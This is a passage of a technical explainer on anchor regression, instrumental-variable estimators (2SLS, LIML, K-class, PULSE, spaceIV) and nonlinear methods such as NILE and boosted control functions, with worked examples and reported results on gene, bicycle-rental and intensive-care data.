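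### Choosing γ

Bühlmann writes that he has "no fully satisfactory proposal yet" for choosing γ. The available methods differ mainly in their assumptions about future environments.

An analyst who knows from outside information roughly how large future shifts will be can use the worst-case theorem to set γ. If the shifts may be three times as large as in training, γ is 9. This assumes that future shifts are in the same directions as the observed ones.

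A second method sets a target for the share of environments with acceptable errors. For jointly normal data, γ is then the quantile for that share of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, such as the earlier value of 3.84 for 95%. The number of anchors does not change the degrees of freedom, because the mean residual is a single normally distributed number. The method assumes that future environments come from the same distribution as past ones. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against relying on the normal formula in practice and prefer to estimate the quantile on held-out data.

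The analyst can choose γ by cross-validation, leaving out whole environments because a random split would hide the differences between them. The model is fitted for several values of γ, and the analyst picks the value with the lowest average error, worst error or error quantile across the environments left out. Bühlmann notes that this assumes the new environment lies within the range of those already observed.

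The criterion used to choose γ can greatly affect the risk in a new region. An extension of the two-region example has five equally large regions in which nutrition adds −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 to talent, with unlimited records. When one region is left out at a time, average error is lowest at a γ of about 2.3 and worst-case error is lowest at γ = 5. If the next region has a shift of 8, which the analyst could not have foreseen from the five regions, these choices give risks of about 9.9 and 6.2, compared with 5 for the invariant coefficient.

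The worst-case criterion can choose γ poorly when some environments are harder to predict than others. If the noise in earnings had variance 10 in the middle region, that region would have the largest error for every γ and would alone determine the choice. Because talent there is average, the criterion would select γ = 0, which gives no protection.

### Evidence from simulated and real data

Bühlmann tested anchor regression in a simulation with invalid instruments. Two anchors and a hidden confounder affected ten predictors. Y depended on two of these predictors, the confounder and, directly, the first anchor. There were 300 training records and 2,000 test records, and the anchors in the test records were multiplied by √10, which made the squared shifts ten times as large. Bühlmann fixed γ at 7 in advance, somewhat too low for this change. Over 100 repetitions, anchor regression had substantially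 smaller prediction errors than OLS, but it did slightly worse without the larger shifts. The two-region example illustrates the possible gain, with a risk of 4.7 for anchor regression and 7.7 for OLS when γ = 7 and the squared shifts are 10. The simulation favours anchor regression because the new environments amplify exactly the differences that were present in training.

#### Gene activity and bicycle rentals

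Rothenhäusler and colleagues applied the method to two real data sets. The first contains the activity of 12,948 genes in human tissue samples, and they used the 13 tissues with more than 300 samples. For 200 randomly chosen target genes, they ranked the other genes by how strongly they predicted the target in one tissue, and counted how many of the top k genes, for k up to 20, were also at the top in another tissue. One ranking used the lasso after adjusting for the anchors. The other used each gene's smallest absolute coefficient as γ varied from 0 to 1, which is a weak form of anchor stability.

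The second ranking replicated better across tissues. The anchors were technical and genetic covariates, and some were not strictly exogenous because they were computed partly from the gene data. The tissue itself could not serve as an anchor because every gene had already been normalised to have mean zero in each tissue. The study also provides little evidence about prediction. A lasso model explained 37% of the variance on average when tested in the same tissue, but in another tissue it did slightly worse than predicting the mean.

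The second data set does test prediction. It contains 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. The predictors were temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, and the anchor was the date, with one level per day. The date is not a plausible instrument, because rentals vary a lot between days for reasons other than the weather. Rothenhäusler and colleagues divided the period into five consecutive blocks, trained on four and tested on the fifth.

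As the theory predicts, larger values of γ reduced the errors on the worst days and slightly increased those on the best days. For the 90% quantile of the daily errors, the best γ was about 2, which lowered that quantile by 10% compared with OLS. This is the most the method could have gained, because the best γ was chosen using the held-out blocks themselves. The formula that assumes normality gives 2.7, which is fairly close. For the 5% quantile, it gives 0.004, but the best value was about 0.35.

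#### Intensive care

Londschien, Burger, Rätsch and Bühlmann ran the largest test so far. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* uses records of about 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. The relation between mortality and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, may for example change between hospitals. Doctors give these drugs to severely ill patients, so patients who receive them are more likely to die, but how much more likely depends on the hospital's treatment policy.

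The models predicted two blood values, lactate 4 hours ahead and creatinine 24 hours ahead, and two emergencies, circulatory failure within 8 hours and acute kidney injury within 48 hours. The anchor was the database label, which is clearly invalid as an instrument because the databases differ in their patients, equipment and measurements. The researchers trained models on six databases, and also used each of the six as the target for a model trained on the other five. They used three more databases, which they expected to be very different, only as targets. One came from a children's hospital in China.

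For creatinine, linear anchor regression with a suitable γ lowered the mean squared error by about 1% to 3% in three of the nine targets and by less in two others. A version based on decision trees lowered it by about 1% in four targets and 3% in the children's hospital. Some targets did not benefit.

These percentages seem small, so the researchers also asked how many patients from the target hospital a local model would need to match each result. In the targets that gained most, matching anchor regression took about twice as many local patients as matching the same model without the penalty. The children's hospital remained difficult, as fewer than 100 of its own patients were enough to match the model for creatinine trained elsewhere. For five of the six training databases, a local model needed roughly 1,500 to 15,000 patients to match one trained on data from the other hospitals.

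These gains also require a good choice of γ. Choosing it by leaving out one database at a time usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the six similar databases but too low for the three unusual ones. Setting γ from the expected size of the shifts was no easier, because the best value also depended on the ordinary penalty on large coefficients. When the researchers increased that penalty tenfold, the best γ fell to about a tenth of its previous value, which the theory does not explain.

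The theory assumes equal noise everywhere, but the databases differed much more in how hard their patients' outcomes were to predict than in how much the penalty helped. Anchor regression also improved some predictions when the anchors were diagnosis codes, which hospitals usually assign at the end of a stay and which the outcome may therefore influence. The study presents this as a sign of robustness, but the theorem no longer applies, so the study does not show which shifts such anchors protect against.

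### Modelling the environment's effect on the outcome

In *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, Slavutsky and Blei (2026) take a different approach to environments that act on Y. They consider hospitals that use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia from X-ray images. No feature of the image can then make the diagnosis independent of the hospital, so methods that search for such a feature, including invariant risk minimisation, cannot find one. It may still be possible to make the mean residuals equal across environments, as in the two-region example with a coefficient of 3.

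Slavutsky and Blei estimate the environment's effect and then average over it. For a numerical outcome, their model is

Y = f(X) + uₑ + noise,

where f is a neural network and uₑ is a random intercept, an amount that environment e adds to every outcome. The intercepts are normally distributed with mean 0 and a variance that the method estimates along with f. For a new environment without recorded outcomes, the intercept is unknown and its expected value is 0, so the prediction is simply f(X). For a yes-or-no outcome, the more likely answer also depends only on f(X), but averaging over the possible intercepts moves the predicted probability closer to one half.

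They aim for a low average error across environments, whereas anchor regression minimises the worst-case error. They prove that the average error, measured by the distance between probability distributions, has two parts. One is the variation between environments that cannot be inferred from X, which no predictor can remove. The other is the distance between the model and the distribution of Y given X in the whole population of environments. The result assumes that new environments come from the same population as the training ones.

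The best coefficient differs between the two aims. Suppose the two-region example instead had many regions, with A normally distributed across them with variance 1. OLS has the lowest average risk, 3.67, compared with 5 for the invariant coefficient and 9 for the causal one. But in a region with a shift of 5, the risk of OLS is 14.3, while that of the invariant coefficient is still 5.

A linear random-intercept model would do slightly worse than OLS on average. With many records per region, its coefficient approaches the within-region value of 2, which has an average risk of 4. The model assumes that the intercepts are unrelated to X, but here the regions with more schooling also have higher intercepts. How much violating this assumption raises the risk varies, since Slavutsky and Blei's simulation has a similar dependence and their model still came close to the lowest possible risk. Invariant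 risk minimisation and a model that ignored the environments did much worse in that simulation.

They also predicted whether molecules were active in four laboratory tests, treating each group of molecules with the same core structure as an environment. The random-intercept model had the highest accuracy in all four tests. In one, it reached 86.6%, compared with 64.9% for the model that ignored the environments and 72.8% for the best invariance method.

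Those figures need a further check because the accuracy of 86.6% was the same to three decimal places in every repetition, as it would be if the model gave every molecule the more common answer. If that answer was correct for 86.6% of the molecules, always giving it a probability of 0.866 would produce an average squared error of 0.116, slightly below the random-intercept model's 0.120. The comparison does not include this constant prediction, so it is unclear how much of the model's advantage comes from modelling the environments and how much from avoiding the other methods' overconfident errors.

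## Estimation with few, similar or small environments

Most calculations so far assumed unlimited data. In a real sample, even a valid instrument can give a poor estimate if the environments barely differ, if each contains only a few records, or if there are too few environments to determine all the coefficients.

### Similar environments

Suppose A has an effect of s on schooling in the running example, so that X ← sA + H + noise, and each group contains 100 people. The true gap in mean schooling is 2s, and the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.2. With s = 1, the true gap is ten standard errors. With s = 0.1, it is only one, and the estimated gap has the wrong sign in about 16% of samples.

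The Wald estimator divides by this gap, so it changes sign or becomes very large when the estimated gap is near zero. When s = 0 and the variables are normally distributed, the estimates scatter around the within-group coefficient, 2, and half of them lie outside the range from 0.78 to 3.22. Larger groups do not narrow this range, because the numerator and denominator shrink at the same rate. Jakobsen and Peters (2022), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, note that 2SLS has finite moments only up to the number of surplus instruments. With two environments and one predictor there is no surplus, so very large errors are common enough that the estimator has no mean.

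The usual 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed. The interval can also be narrowest when the estimate is wrong, because the standard error is proportional to the spread of the residuals. The residual variance within groups is 5 at the causal coefficient but only 3 at b = 2.

Econometricians check for this problem with the first-stage F statistic, which compares the variation in the mean of X between environments with what sampling error alone would produce. With two groups, F is the squared gap between their sample means divided by the squared standard error of that gap. If the sample gap equals the true one, F is 100 for s = 1 and 1 for s = 0.1. A common rule of thumb is that F should be at least 10, which at s = 0.1 would require about 1,000 people in each group. An ordinary 5% test of relevance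 has a much lower threshold, which ranged from 1.55 to 4.04 in simulations by Jakobsen and Peters, so an instrument can pass that test and still be too weak for 2SLS.

If the environments do not change X, the label is useless as an instrument. The analyst needs another source of information, such as the changes in the outcome equation that Schur and colleagues use in outstrumental variable regression.

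### The Anderson-Rubin confidence set

The Anderson-Rubin test checks whether mean residuals are equal across environments, without dividing by the gap in mean X. Its confidence set contains every candidate coefficient b that the test does not reject. If the instrument is valid, the mean residuals are equal at the causal coefficient however little the environments shift X, so in large samples a 95% set contains that coefficient 95% of the time.

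The table compares this set with the usual interval for two groups of 100 people. It assumes the sample gaps equal the true ones, so the 2SLS estimate is exactly 1 in every row.

| Effect of A on X (s) | F | Usual 95% interval | Anderson-Rubin 95% set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.69 to 1.31 | 0.64 to 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.38 to 1.62 | 0.12 to 1.52 |
| 0.2 | 4 | −0.5 to 2.5 | −49 to 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −2.1 to 4.1 | every number |

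The last set is unbounded because the residual Y − Xb is almost entirely −Xb when b is huge, so testing whether the residual has the same mean in both groups amounts to testing whether X does. If the test does not reject equal means of X, it does not reject arbitrarily large values of b either. With one predictor, the set is bounded exactly when F exceeds the critical value of the test, which is 3.84 here. At s = 0.19, where F is just below 3.84, the set consists of all values below 2.3 and all values above 33.

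An unbounded set correctly reflects that the data contain almost no information about the effect. The usual interval cannot show this because it is always finite. Jakobsen and Peters cite a 1997 result by Dufour that confidence regions are unbounded with large probability when instruments are weak.

With surplus environments, the set can also be empty, which is much like a rejection by the overidentification test. The test used to construct the set spreads its power over every possible difference between environments, so it is less able to reject a wrong coefficient when there are many surplus instruments.

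### Many small environments

We can use the running example to calculate how much bias remains in 2SLS when there are many small environments. Suppose each environment has n people, and the shifts in X have variance 1 across environments. The mean of X in an environment is its shift plus the average of H + noise. That average has variance 2/n, so the environment means of X have variance 1 + 2/n.

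The average talent of n people is not exactly zero, and it affects the means of both schooling and earnings. It adds 2/n to the covariance of the two means, so 2SLS converges to

(1 + 4/n) / (1 + 2/n).

This is 5/3 at n = 1, where each person is their own environment and the regression on means is OLS. It is 1.5 at n = 2 and about 1.09 at n = 20. Adding more environments of the same size makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. With 1,000 environments of two people, the usual 95% interval is about 1.44 to 1.56.

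The F statistic, which is about 1 + n/2 here, measures how large the problem is. The limit of 2SLS can be written as 1 + 1/F. The within-group coefficient has an error of 1, so 2SLS has 1/F of that error. At F = 10 this is a tenth of the error, which is one rationale for the rule of thumb.

### Splitting the sample

The bias arises because the same people's talent enters both the instrument's prediction of X and the outcome. Split-sample estimators use different people for each. Divide every environment into two halves, let X̄₁ be the mean of X in the first half, and let X̄₂ and Ȳ₂ be the means in the second. Then compute

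b = Σₑ X̄₁Ȳ₂ / Σₑ X̄₁X̄₂.

The two halves share only the environment's shift, so both sums, divided by the number of environments, converge to 1, and their ratio converges to the causal coefficient. This works for any n of at least 2.

X̄₁ serves as an instrument for the second half and does not replace its X, because regressing Ȳ₂ directly on X̄₁ would divide by the variance of X̄₁, which includes sampling error. The result would be 1/(1 + 4/n), or 1/3 at n = 2. Schur and colleagues note this shrinkage towards zero in the literature on the split-sample estimator that Angrist and Krueger proposed in 1995.

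Jackknife instruments apply the same idea without dividing the data in half. Each person's instrument is the mean of X among the *other* people in the same environment. With n = 2, each person's schooling is the instrument for the other's. This uses everyone's data in the estimate while keeping each person's talent out of their own instrument.

Another remedy is limited information maximum likelihood (LIML), which chooses the b with the smallest Anderson-Rubin statistic. In the example, the variance of the mean residuals is (1 − b)² + V(b)/n, where V(b) is the variance of the residuals within environments. Dividing by V(b) gives

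(1 − b)² / V(b) + 1/n.

Sampling error adds the same 1/n for every b, so the minimum is at b = 1. 2SLS minimises only the numerator, so the term V(b)/n shifts its estimate towards the within-group coefficient.

None of these methods helps if the environments together contain little information about X. The denominator of the split-sample estimator can also be close to zero, and LIML has no finite mean or variance.

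### Small environments with unpaired data

When researchers measure X and Y on different cells, small environments cause a different bias. The cells' hidden characteristics can no longer enter both means, so nothing pulls the estimate towards OLS. But the sampling error in X̄ still inflates the denominator. With n cells for X in each environment, the running example gives

1 / (1 + 2/n),

which is 0.5 at n = 2 and 0.91 at n = 20. Schur and colleagues prove that the standard two-sample estimator shrinks towards zero in this way whenever the number of environments grows and the number of records in each does not.

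The remedy, SplitUP, splits only the X records. It replaces the squared mean of X in the denominator with products of means from different parts of the data, whose sampling errors are independent and average out. A single random split makes the result noisy, so the method averages over many. The average over all possible splits has a simple formula: the usual denominator minus the terms in which a record is multiplied by itself. The jackknife leaves out a person's own record on the same principle.

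In simulations with many environments, SplitUP was the only method whose error disappeared as environments were added. With few environments and many records in each, its extra variance made it slightly worse than an estimator without splitting, especially in small samples. Splitting is therefore useful mainly when there are many small environments.

### Too few environments

With fewer than p + 1 environments, many coefficient vectors are invariant, even with unlimited records. In the earlier example with two predictors and two environments, these vectors formed the line 2b₁ + b₂ = 5, which contains the causal pair (1, 3). The analyst needs a further criterion to choose a point on the line.

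One criterion is sparsity, the assumption that few predictors affect Y. It would fail in this example, because the sparsest solutions are (2.5, 0) and (0, 5), but both predictors have an effect. Pfister and Peters give three conditions under which the sparsest invariant coefficient is the causal one:

- The environments shift the true causes in enough directions to determine their coefficients, if we knew which predictors they were.
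- No other set of predictors reproduces the shifts in Y by a numerical coincidence.
- No other set of the same size has shifts that span the same directions as those of the true causes.

The last condition fails if, for example, the mean of the only cause is 1 higher in the second environment than in the first and 2 higher in the third, while the mean of another predictor is 2 and 4 higher. Either predictor alone can then explain the differences in the mean of Y.

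Coincidences are improbable when every predictor precedes Y, but not when some predictors are consequences of Y. For example, if Y is earnings, schooling and work experience determine it, and the environments affect savings only through earnings, then differences in savings between environments are proportional to differences in earnings. Savings alone can then explain every difference in earnings, so the search for the sparsest solution selects savings instead of the two real causes.

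Pfister and Peters's estimator, spaceIV, starts with single predictors. It fits LIML to each one, keeps the one with the smallest Anderson-Rubin statistic and tests whether its mean residuals are equal across environments. If the test rejects equality, spaceIV repeats the procedure with all pairs, then all triples, up to a size limit that the analyst sets. It returns the first solution that passes, or a warning if none does. With a 5% test and under the three conditions, the probability that the estimate is close to the causal coefficient approaches 95% as the sample grows.

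The simulations covered 2,000 random systems with 20 predictors, two of which affected Y, and only ten instruments. In the 1,867 systems where the conditions held, the median error of spaceIV approached zero as the sample grew, but the median error of a sparse version of OLS did not. In 83 systems, several pairs of predictors fitted equally well, so even a method given the correct number of causes could choose the wrong pair. In the other 50, knowing the true causes would not have been enough to estimate their effects.

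When several sets of the same smallest size pass the test, the analyst can be more cautious and report only the predictors that all of them share. Under the first two conditions, the probability that every reported predictor is a true cause is at least 95% in large samples. In the example with gaps of 1 and 2, the two candidate sets share no predictors, so the analyst would report no causes.

Alternatively, the analyst can choose the invariant coefficient that predicts best on the training data. On the line 2b₁ + b₂ = 5, this is (4/3, 7/3), the pair that anchor regression approaches as γ grows. Jakobsen and Peters interpret this as choosing the causal model with the least confounding among all those that fit the data, where confounding is measured by how much the model's squared error exceeds that of OLS. The real system may have more confounding than the minimum the data allow, as it does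 in this example, so the choice is easier to defend for prediction than for estimating causal effects.

### K-class estimators

With weak instruments, it can be worth accepting some of the bias of OLS in exchange for its smaller variance. Econometricians have done this since the 1950s with K-class estimators, which Henri Theil introduced. For κ between 0 and 1, they minimise

(1 − κ) × (average squared residual) + κ × (average square of the part explained by A).

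Dividing by 1 − κ leaves the unexplained part with a weight of 1 and gives the explained part a weight of 1 + κ/(1 − κ). This is anchor regression with

γ = 1 / (1 − κ).

κ = 0 gives OLS, κ = 3/4 corresponds to γ = 4, and κ = 1, where γ is infinite, gives 2SLS. LIML is also a K-class estimator, but with surplus instruments its κ is usually above 1, outside the range that anchor regression covers.

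Fuller's estimators take the κ of LIML and subtract a/(n − q), where n is now the total number of records, q is the number of instruments and a is a constant. This gives them a finite mean and variance under suitable conditions. Setting a = 1 makes the estimate approximately unbiased, while a = 4 is meant to give a low mean squared error. With two environments and 200 records, a = 4 corresponds to a γ of about 50. If the sample gaps equal the true ones in the running example, this gives a coefficient of 1.04 when the instrument is strong (s = 1), which is close to 2SLS, and 1.80 when it is weak (s = 0.1), which is close to OLS.

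Jakobsen and Peters use the correspondence to transfer anchor regression's worst-case guarantee to K-class estimators with κ below 1. The guarantee requires κ to be fixed in advance, so it does not cover LIML or Fuller's estimators, whose κ depends on the data.

### PULSE

Jakobsen and Peters also propose an estimator that uses a test to choose γ. The p-uncorrelated least squares estimator, or PULSE, is the coefficient with the smallest squared error on the training data among all those that the test does not reject. The test is a close variant of the Anderson-Rubin test. It multiplies the number of records by the share of the squared residual that A explains, and compares the result with a chi-squared threshold. PULSE then works as follows:

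1. Test the 2SLS coefficient. If the test rejects it, issue a warning and return another estimator, such as Fuller's. This can happen only with surplus instruments.
2. Otherwise, test the OLS coefficient. If it passes, return it, with a message that OLS was accepted.
3. If OLS fails, increase γ from 1 until the anchor regression coefficient just passes. The test statistic falls steadily as γ rises, so repeatedly halving the search interval finds this point quickly.

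The set of accepted coefficients can have a shape that would normally make it hard to search for the best predictor. But Jakobsen and Peters prove that the best predictor lies on the path from OLS to 2SLS, so it is enough to search over γ.

In the running example with s = 1 and sample gaps equal to the true ones, 200 records give a PULSE coefficient of about 1.28 and a γ of about 5.1. With 20,000 records, the coefficient is 1.03 and γ is 63. The estimate converges to the causal coefficient, but whenever the test rejects OLS, PULSE returns the coefficient at the edge of the accepted set nearest to OLS, so the estimate is shifted towards the confounded OLS coefficient by roughly two standard errors. With s = 0.1 and 200 records, the test accepts OLS and PULSE returns a coefficient of about 2.

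This bias can be worthwhile when confounding is weak. Jakobsen and Peters simulated systems with one predictor, 1 to 30 instruments and 50 to 150 records, and compared PULSE with OLS, 2SLS and Fuller's estimators with a = 1 and a = 4. PULSE often had a lower mean squared error than 2SLS and both Fuller estimators when F was below 10 and the correlation between the noise in X and everything else that affects Y was at most 0.2. With the weakest instruments, this was also true under stronger confounding. But OLS had an even lower error when both the instruments and the confounding were weak. Under strong confounding, PULSE beat OLS but was generally more biased than 2SLS and the Fuller estimators. They left out LIML because they compared only estimators known to have a finite variance when there are enough instruments.

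The results were less clear with two predictors. In 4.6% of 10,000 random systems with two instruments and 50 records, PULSE had a lower mean squared error than Fuller's estimator with a = 4 for every weighted sum of the coefficients. Fuller's estimator was never better for every weighted sum, and in the other 95.4% of systems the better estimator depended on the weighted sum.

On real data, PULSE's estimate can depend heavily on the power of its test. In the quarter-of-birth study, the test accepted OLS in every model, so PULSE returned the ordinary association between schooling and earnings. Confounding may be weak there, or the instruments may be too weak or too numerous for the test to detect it.

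Jakobsen and Peters also estimated how protection against expropriation affects the logarithm of GDP per person in 64 countries, using the death rates of early European settlers as the instrument. In the simplest model, the estimates were 0.52 for OLS, 0.66 for PULSE, 0.86 for Fuller's estimator with a = 4 and 0.94 for 2SLS. The test accepted OLS in four of the eight models. They then held out the countries with the most extreme settler death rates and predicted their GDP from the rest. PULSE and Fuller's estimator tended to predict better than OLS or 2SLS, depending on how extreme the held-out countries were.

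## Nonlinear models and shifts beyond the training data

Two environments can determine a single coefficient, but if the effect of X on Y is a curve, so that Y ← f(X) + U, a few environments leave much of the shape of f undetermined.

In the running example, suppose that H and the noise terms are normal, and that the analyst does not know that f is a straight line. In a group with A = a, X has mean a and variance 2, so X² has mean a² + 2, which is 3 in both groups. The true function is x, but x + c(x² − 3) therefore also has a mean residual of zero in both groups for every c. A third group with A = 0 rules these curves out, but x³ − 7x averages zero in all three groups, so x + c(x³ − 7x) still has a mean residual of zero in each. With c = 0.1, this function overpredicts by 6 on average in a new group with A = 4.

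In this example, m environments determine a polynomial of degree m − 1, which has m coefficients. Christiansen and colleagues similarly require, for any curve with a fixed number of parameters, at least as many functions of the instrument as parameters.

### Solving for an unknown curve

An analyst who does not want to assume a polynomial can require

E[Y − f(X) | A] = 0,

meaning that the mean residual is zero at every value of A. Newey and James Powell proposed this approach, nonparametric instrumental variable estimation, in 2003. If two functions both satisfy the condition, their difference averages zero at every value of A. The condition therefore determines f exactly when no function of X other than zero has this property, which econometricians call completeness. A label with a few values cannot meet this requirement if X is continuous. In the running example, an A that varies continuously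 over an interval does meet it.

Even then, small errors in the data can cause large errors in f. We can estimate E[Y | A] by ordinary regression, but we have to recover f from its averages E[f(X) | A], and averaging removes detail. Adding the wave sin(3x) to f changes those averages by at most e⁻⁹, or about 0.00012, because people with the same A have widely spread values of X and the peaks and troughs nearly cancel. Estimating the mean residual at one value of A that precisely would take over 300 million records. In practice, we therefore cannot tell f from f plus a rapid wave using the data alone. Estimators have to rule out such waves, for example by penalising curvature, so the result depends partly on how smooth the analyst assumes f to be.

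### What the training data can determine

Several models may fit the training data equally well but differ in new environments. Christiansen and colleagues define *distribution generalisation* as the existence of one predictor that comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible worst-case risk in each of these models. This is possible whenever the models give the same distribution of X and Y under every intervention considered (Proposition 4.1).

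Proposition 4.2, the earlier result for a confounder of unknown scale, shows that it can be impossible even when the training data identify the causal coefficient. A simple version of its example is

- X ← A + H/σ + noise
- Y ← X + H/σ + noise

where H has standard deviation σ and the noise terms have variance 1. Only H/σ enters the equations, and its variance is always 1, so the training data are the same for every σ. Now suppose that a new environment sets X equal to H, for example by giving people schooling in proportion to their talent. The best coefficient there is 1 + 1/σ, with a risk of 1.

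| σ | Best coefficient | Risk of b = 2 | Risk of b = 1 (causal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.81 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 82 | 2 |

No amount of training data reveals which row applies, and no coefficient comes close to the lowest risk in all three.

This intervention changes how the confounder enters X without removing its influence. The positive results exclude such cases by requiring the set of interventions on X to be *well-behaved*, meaning that either all of them preserve the confounding, as shifts do, or at least one removes it. The table lists what the model and the training data must determine for such sets.

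| Intervention on | X stays in the training range | X leaves the training range |
|---|---|---|
| X | f on that range | f on that range and how it continues |
| A | f on that range and how A moves X | f on that range, how it continues and how A moves X |

Knowing the causal function f on the training range is useful even when f is not the best predictor. Subtracting f(X) from Y gives U for every training record, which shows how U varies with the unexplained part of X. The analyst can then calculate the effect of any shift that keeps X within that range (Proposition 4.3).

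The training data contain no information about f outside their range, so the assumed class of functions has to determine how f continues. Polynomials of a fixed degree are one such class, and smooth functions that continue as straight lines beyond the range are another. With such a class, generalisation is possible however far the test data are from the training data (Proposition 4.4). If f could be any continuous function, every predictor might perform arbitrarily badly (Proposition 4.7).

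A limit on the slope of f is a compromise. If the slope is at most K and test values are at most δ outside the training range, two functions that agree on that range can differ by at most 2δK. When every intervention removes the confounding, the worst-case risk is within 4δ²K² of the best possible (part of Proposition 4.5). With K = 2 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.16, small compared with U's variance of 5 in the running example. For interventions that preserve the confounding, the corresponding bound in Proposition 4.6 is about 14.8, too loose to be useful here.

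Handling interventions on A requires knowing how A affects X (Proposition 4.8). A regression of X on A provides this for values of A that occur in training, but extrapolating to new values requires another assumption. With hidden confounding, this assumption matters even if f is known to be linear (Proposition 4.9). If the effect of A on X could be any continuous function, setting A to an unseen value could shift X by any amount, and every predictor except the causal one could do arbitrarily badly. Linear anchor regression avoids this problem by assuming that A acts linearly.

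An unseen hospital raises the same problem, because the analyst cannot tell from the labels of ten other hospitals how far it will shift X. But if the next patients come from an unknown mixture of those ten, the analyst does not need to identify f, because the training data already show the distribution of X and Y in each hospital.

### NILE

Christiansen and colleagues developed the Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator (NILE) for one continuous predictor and one continuous instrument. It represents f within the training range by a spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomials, and extends the curve beyond each end of that range as a straight line with the same slope as the curve at that end.

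A spline with 50 coefficients needs at least 50 instruments, so NILE creates them by applying 50 spline functions to A. It then minimises the sum of three terms:

- the squared error on the training data
- λ times the squared part of the residual that the functions of A explain
- a penalty on the curvature of f

The first two terms resemble anchor regression with γ = 1 + λ. As in PULSE, λ is the smallest value at which a test no longer rejects the fitted function. The fitted function's worst-case risk approaches the lowest possible as the sample grows if the spline class contains the true f, the instruments are rich enough and at least one new environment removes the confounding (Proposition 5.1).

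In their main simulations, Christiansen and colleagues compared NILE with a standard nonparametric instrumental variable estimator and with a spline regression that ignores confounding but extrapolates linearly. The simulations used 200 records and random functions that continue as straight lines outside the training range, so NILE's assumption of linear extrapolation held. In the test environments, X was set to fixed values, some far outside that range. With confounding, the standard instrumental variable estimator was slightly better within the range, but NILE was clearly better outside it. Without confounding, or when A had no effect on X, NILE gave practically the same results as the spline regression.

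In a separate benchmark without extrapolation, NILE estimated a curve more accurately than several other nonlinear instrumental variable methods, even when it used only half the data. The straight-line rule can't explain this advantage, and Christiansen and colleagues suggest that it comes from the way NILE chooses λ. As predictors are added, the number of spline functions grows so quickly that the calculation soon becomes burdensome.

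### Control functions

The control function approach avoids the unstable inversion by using V = X − E[X | A], the part of X that the environment does not explain. If the mean of U depends on X and A only through V, then

E[Y | X, V] = f(X) + E[U | V].

The last term is the control function, and a regression of Y on X and V estimates the sum. In the running example with a general f, people with schooling x earn f(x) + x + 1 on average in the group with A = −1 and f(x) + x − 1 in the other. If the control function is linear, the gap of 2 means its slope is 1. Subtracting the control function then gives f at every x that occurs in both groups, so two environments are enough to estimate f as a curve.

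This result depends on the control function being linear. If the control function could have any shape, f(x) + sin(πx) would also fit the data. Because sin(πx) repeats every 2 units and the groups are 2 units apart, the added term is the same function of V in both groups, and subtracting that function from the control function would cancel it.

### Boosted control functions

With several predictors and too few environments, even a linear control function may not identify f. In *Boosted Control Functions*, Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023) instead look for the predictor that performs best under shifts. They assume that environments shift the means of the predictors linearly and leave the joint distribution of U and V unchanged. They also allow A to affect Y directly if the projectability condition holds.

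Their predictor has to satisfy a stronger form of invariance than the usual conditions on training data. The residual must have the same distribution in every possible test environment, including those not yet observed. One of their examples shows why training data alone are not enough:

- X ← A + V
- Y ← V + noise

V and the noise are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and X has no effect on Y, so f = 0. The training environments have A = −1 and A = +1. One candidate function equals x + 1 for x from −2 to 0 and x − 1 for x above 0 and up to 2, and is constant outside that range. In both training environments it equals V, so its residual is the noise, which is independent of A. Its training risk is 1/3, compared with 2/3 for the true function. In a new environment with A = 3, its risk rises to 5/3, while the true function's risk is still 2/3.

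A third training environment at A = 0 would break this independence, but the mean residual there would still be zero, so both functions would still satisfy the nonparametric condition. If that environment has a sixth of the records and the other two share the rest equally, the wrong function still has the lower training risk, 1/2.

The boosted control function starts with f and adds the best prediction of the control function from those combinations of the predictors that the environments do not shift. In the earlier example with two predictors, X₁ shifts twice as far as X₂, so X₁ − 2X₂ does not shift. It still contains information about talent, and the best prediction of the control function from it is (X₁ − 2X₂)/3. Adding this to X₁ + 3X₂ gives (4/3)X₁ + (7/3)X₂, the predictor that anchor regression approaches as γ grows. The boosted control function is identified even though f is not.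 Starting from another invariant solution, such as 2.5X₁, gives the same result because the control function changes to compensate.

Gnecco and colleagues prove identification in two settings. In the first, A is categorical, the control function is linear and the distributions of X overlap between enough environments. In the second, A is continuous, the joint support of A and V is convex, and both functions are differentiable. The boosted control function then has the lowest worst-case risk if the possible shifts are strong enough and the function class determines how to extrapolate.

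The simulations used 10 predictors, 5 exogenous variables, 1,000 training records and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. When the test shifts were up to ten times as large as in training, the estimator's error stayed almost constant and close to the theoretical optimum. Its error was also lower than that of the true causal function, which ignores the information in the combinations that do not shift. An ordinary forest predicted better than the estimator without extra shifts, especially when the environments shifted many directions, but much worse under strong shifts. This design suits forests because the true function was a decision tree, which is constant beyond its last split.

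Gnecco and colleagues also predicted median house values in 20,640 Californian neighbourhoods. They used latitude and longitude as exogenous variables, not as predictors. Their method outperformed standard prediction under unseen shifts and had similar accuracy otherwise.

### Anchor boosting

Anchor boosting applies the anchor regression penalty to any machine learning method. At each step, it takes the current residuals, multiplies by γ the part that A explains, fits the method to the result, and adds a tenth of that fit to the prediction.

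One simulation shows how much prediction error depends on extrapolation. Y depended on two of ten predictors through a linear part and two step functions, and the anchors and a hidden confounder also affected Y. The training data had 300 records, and γ was 7. On the strong-shift test data, where the anchors averaged 10 instead of 0, anchor boosting with random forests had about twice the median error of an ordinary forest. A forest's predictions stop changing outside the training range, but the linear part of the true function keeps changing.

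With a linear model fitted first and a forest then fitted to its residuals, anchor boosting now had a median error 83% lower than the same combination without the penalty, but only 15% lower than the ordinary forest. These figures imply that the combination without the penalty had about five times the forest's error, probably because it extended a confounded slope far outside the training data. Adding a way to extrapolate helped only when the method also corrected that slope.

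### Synthetic environments

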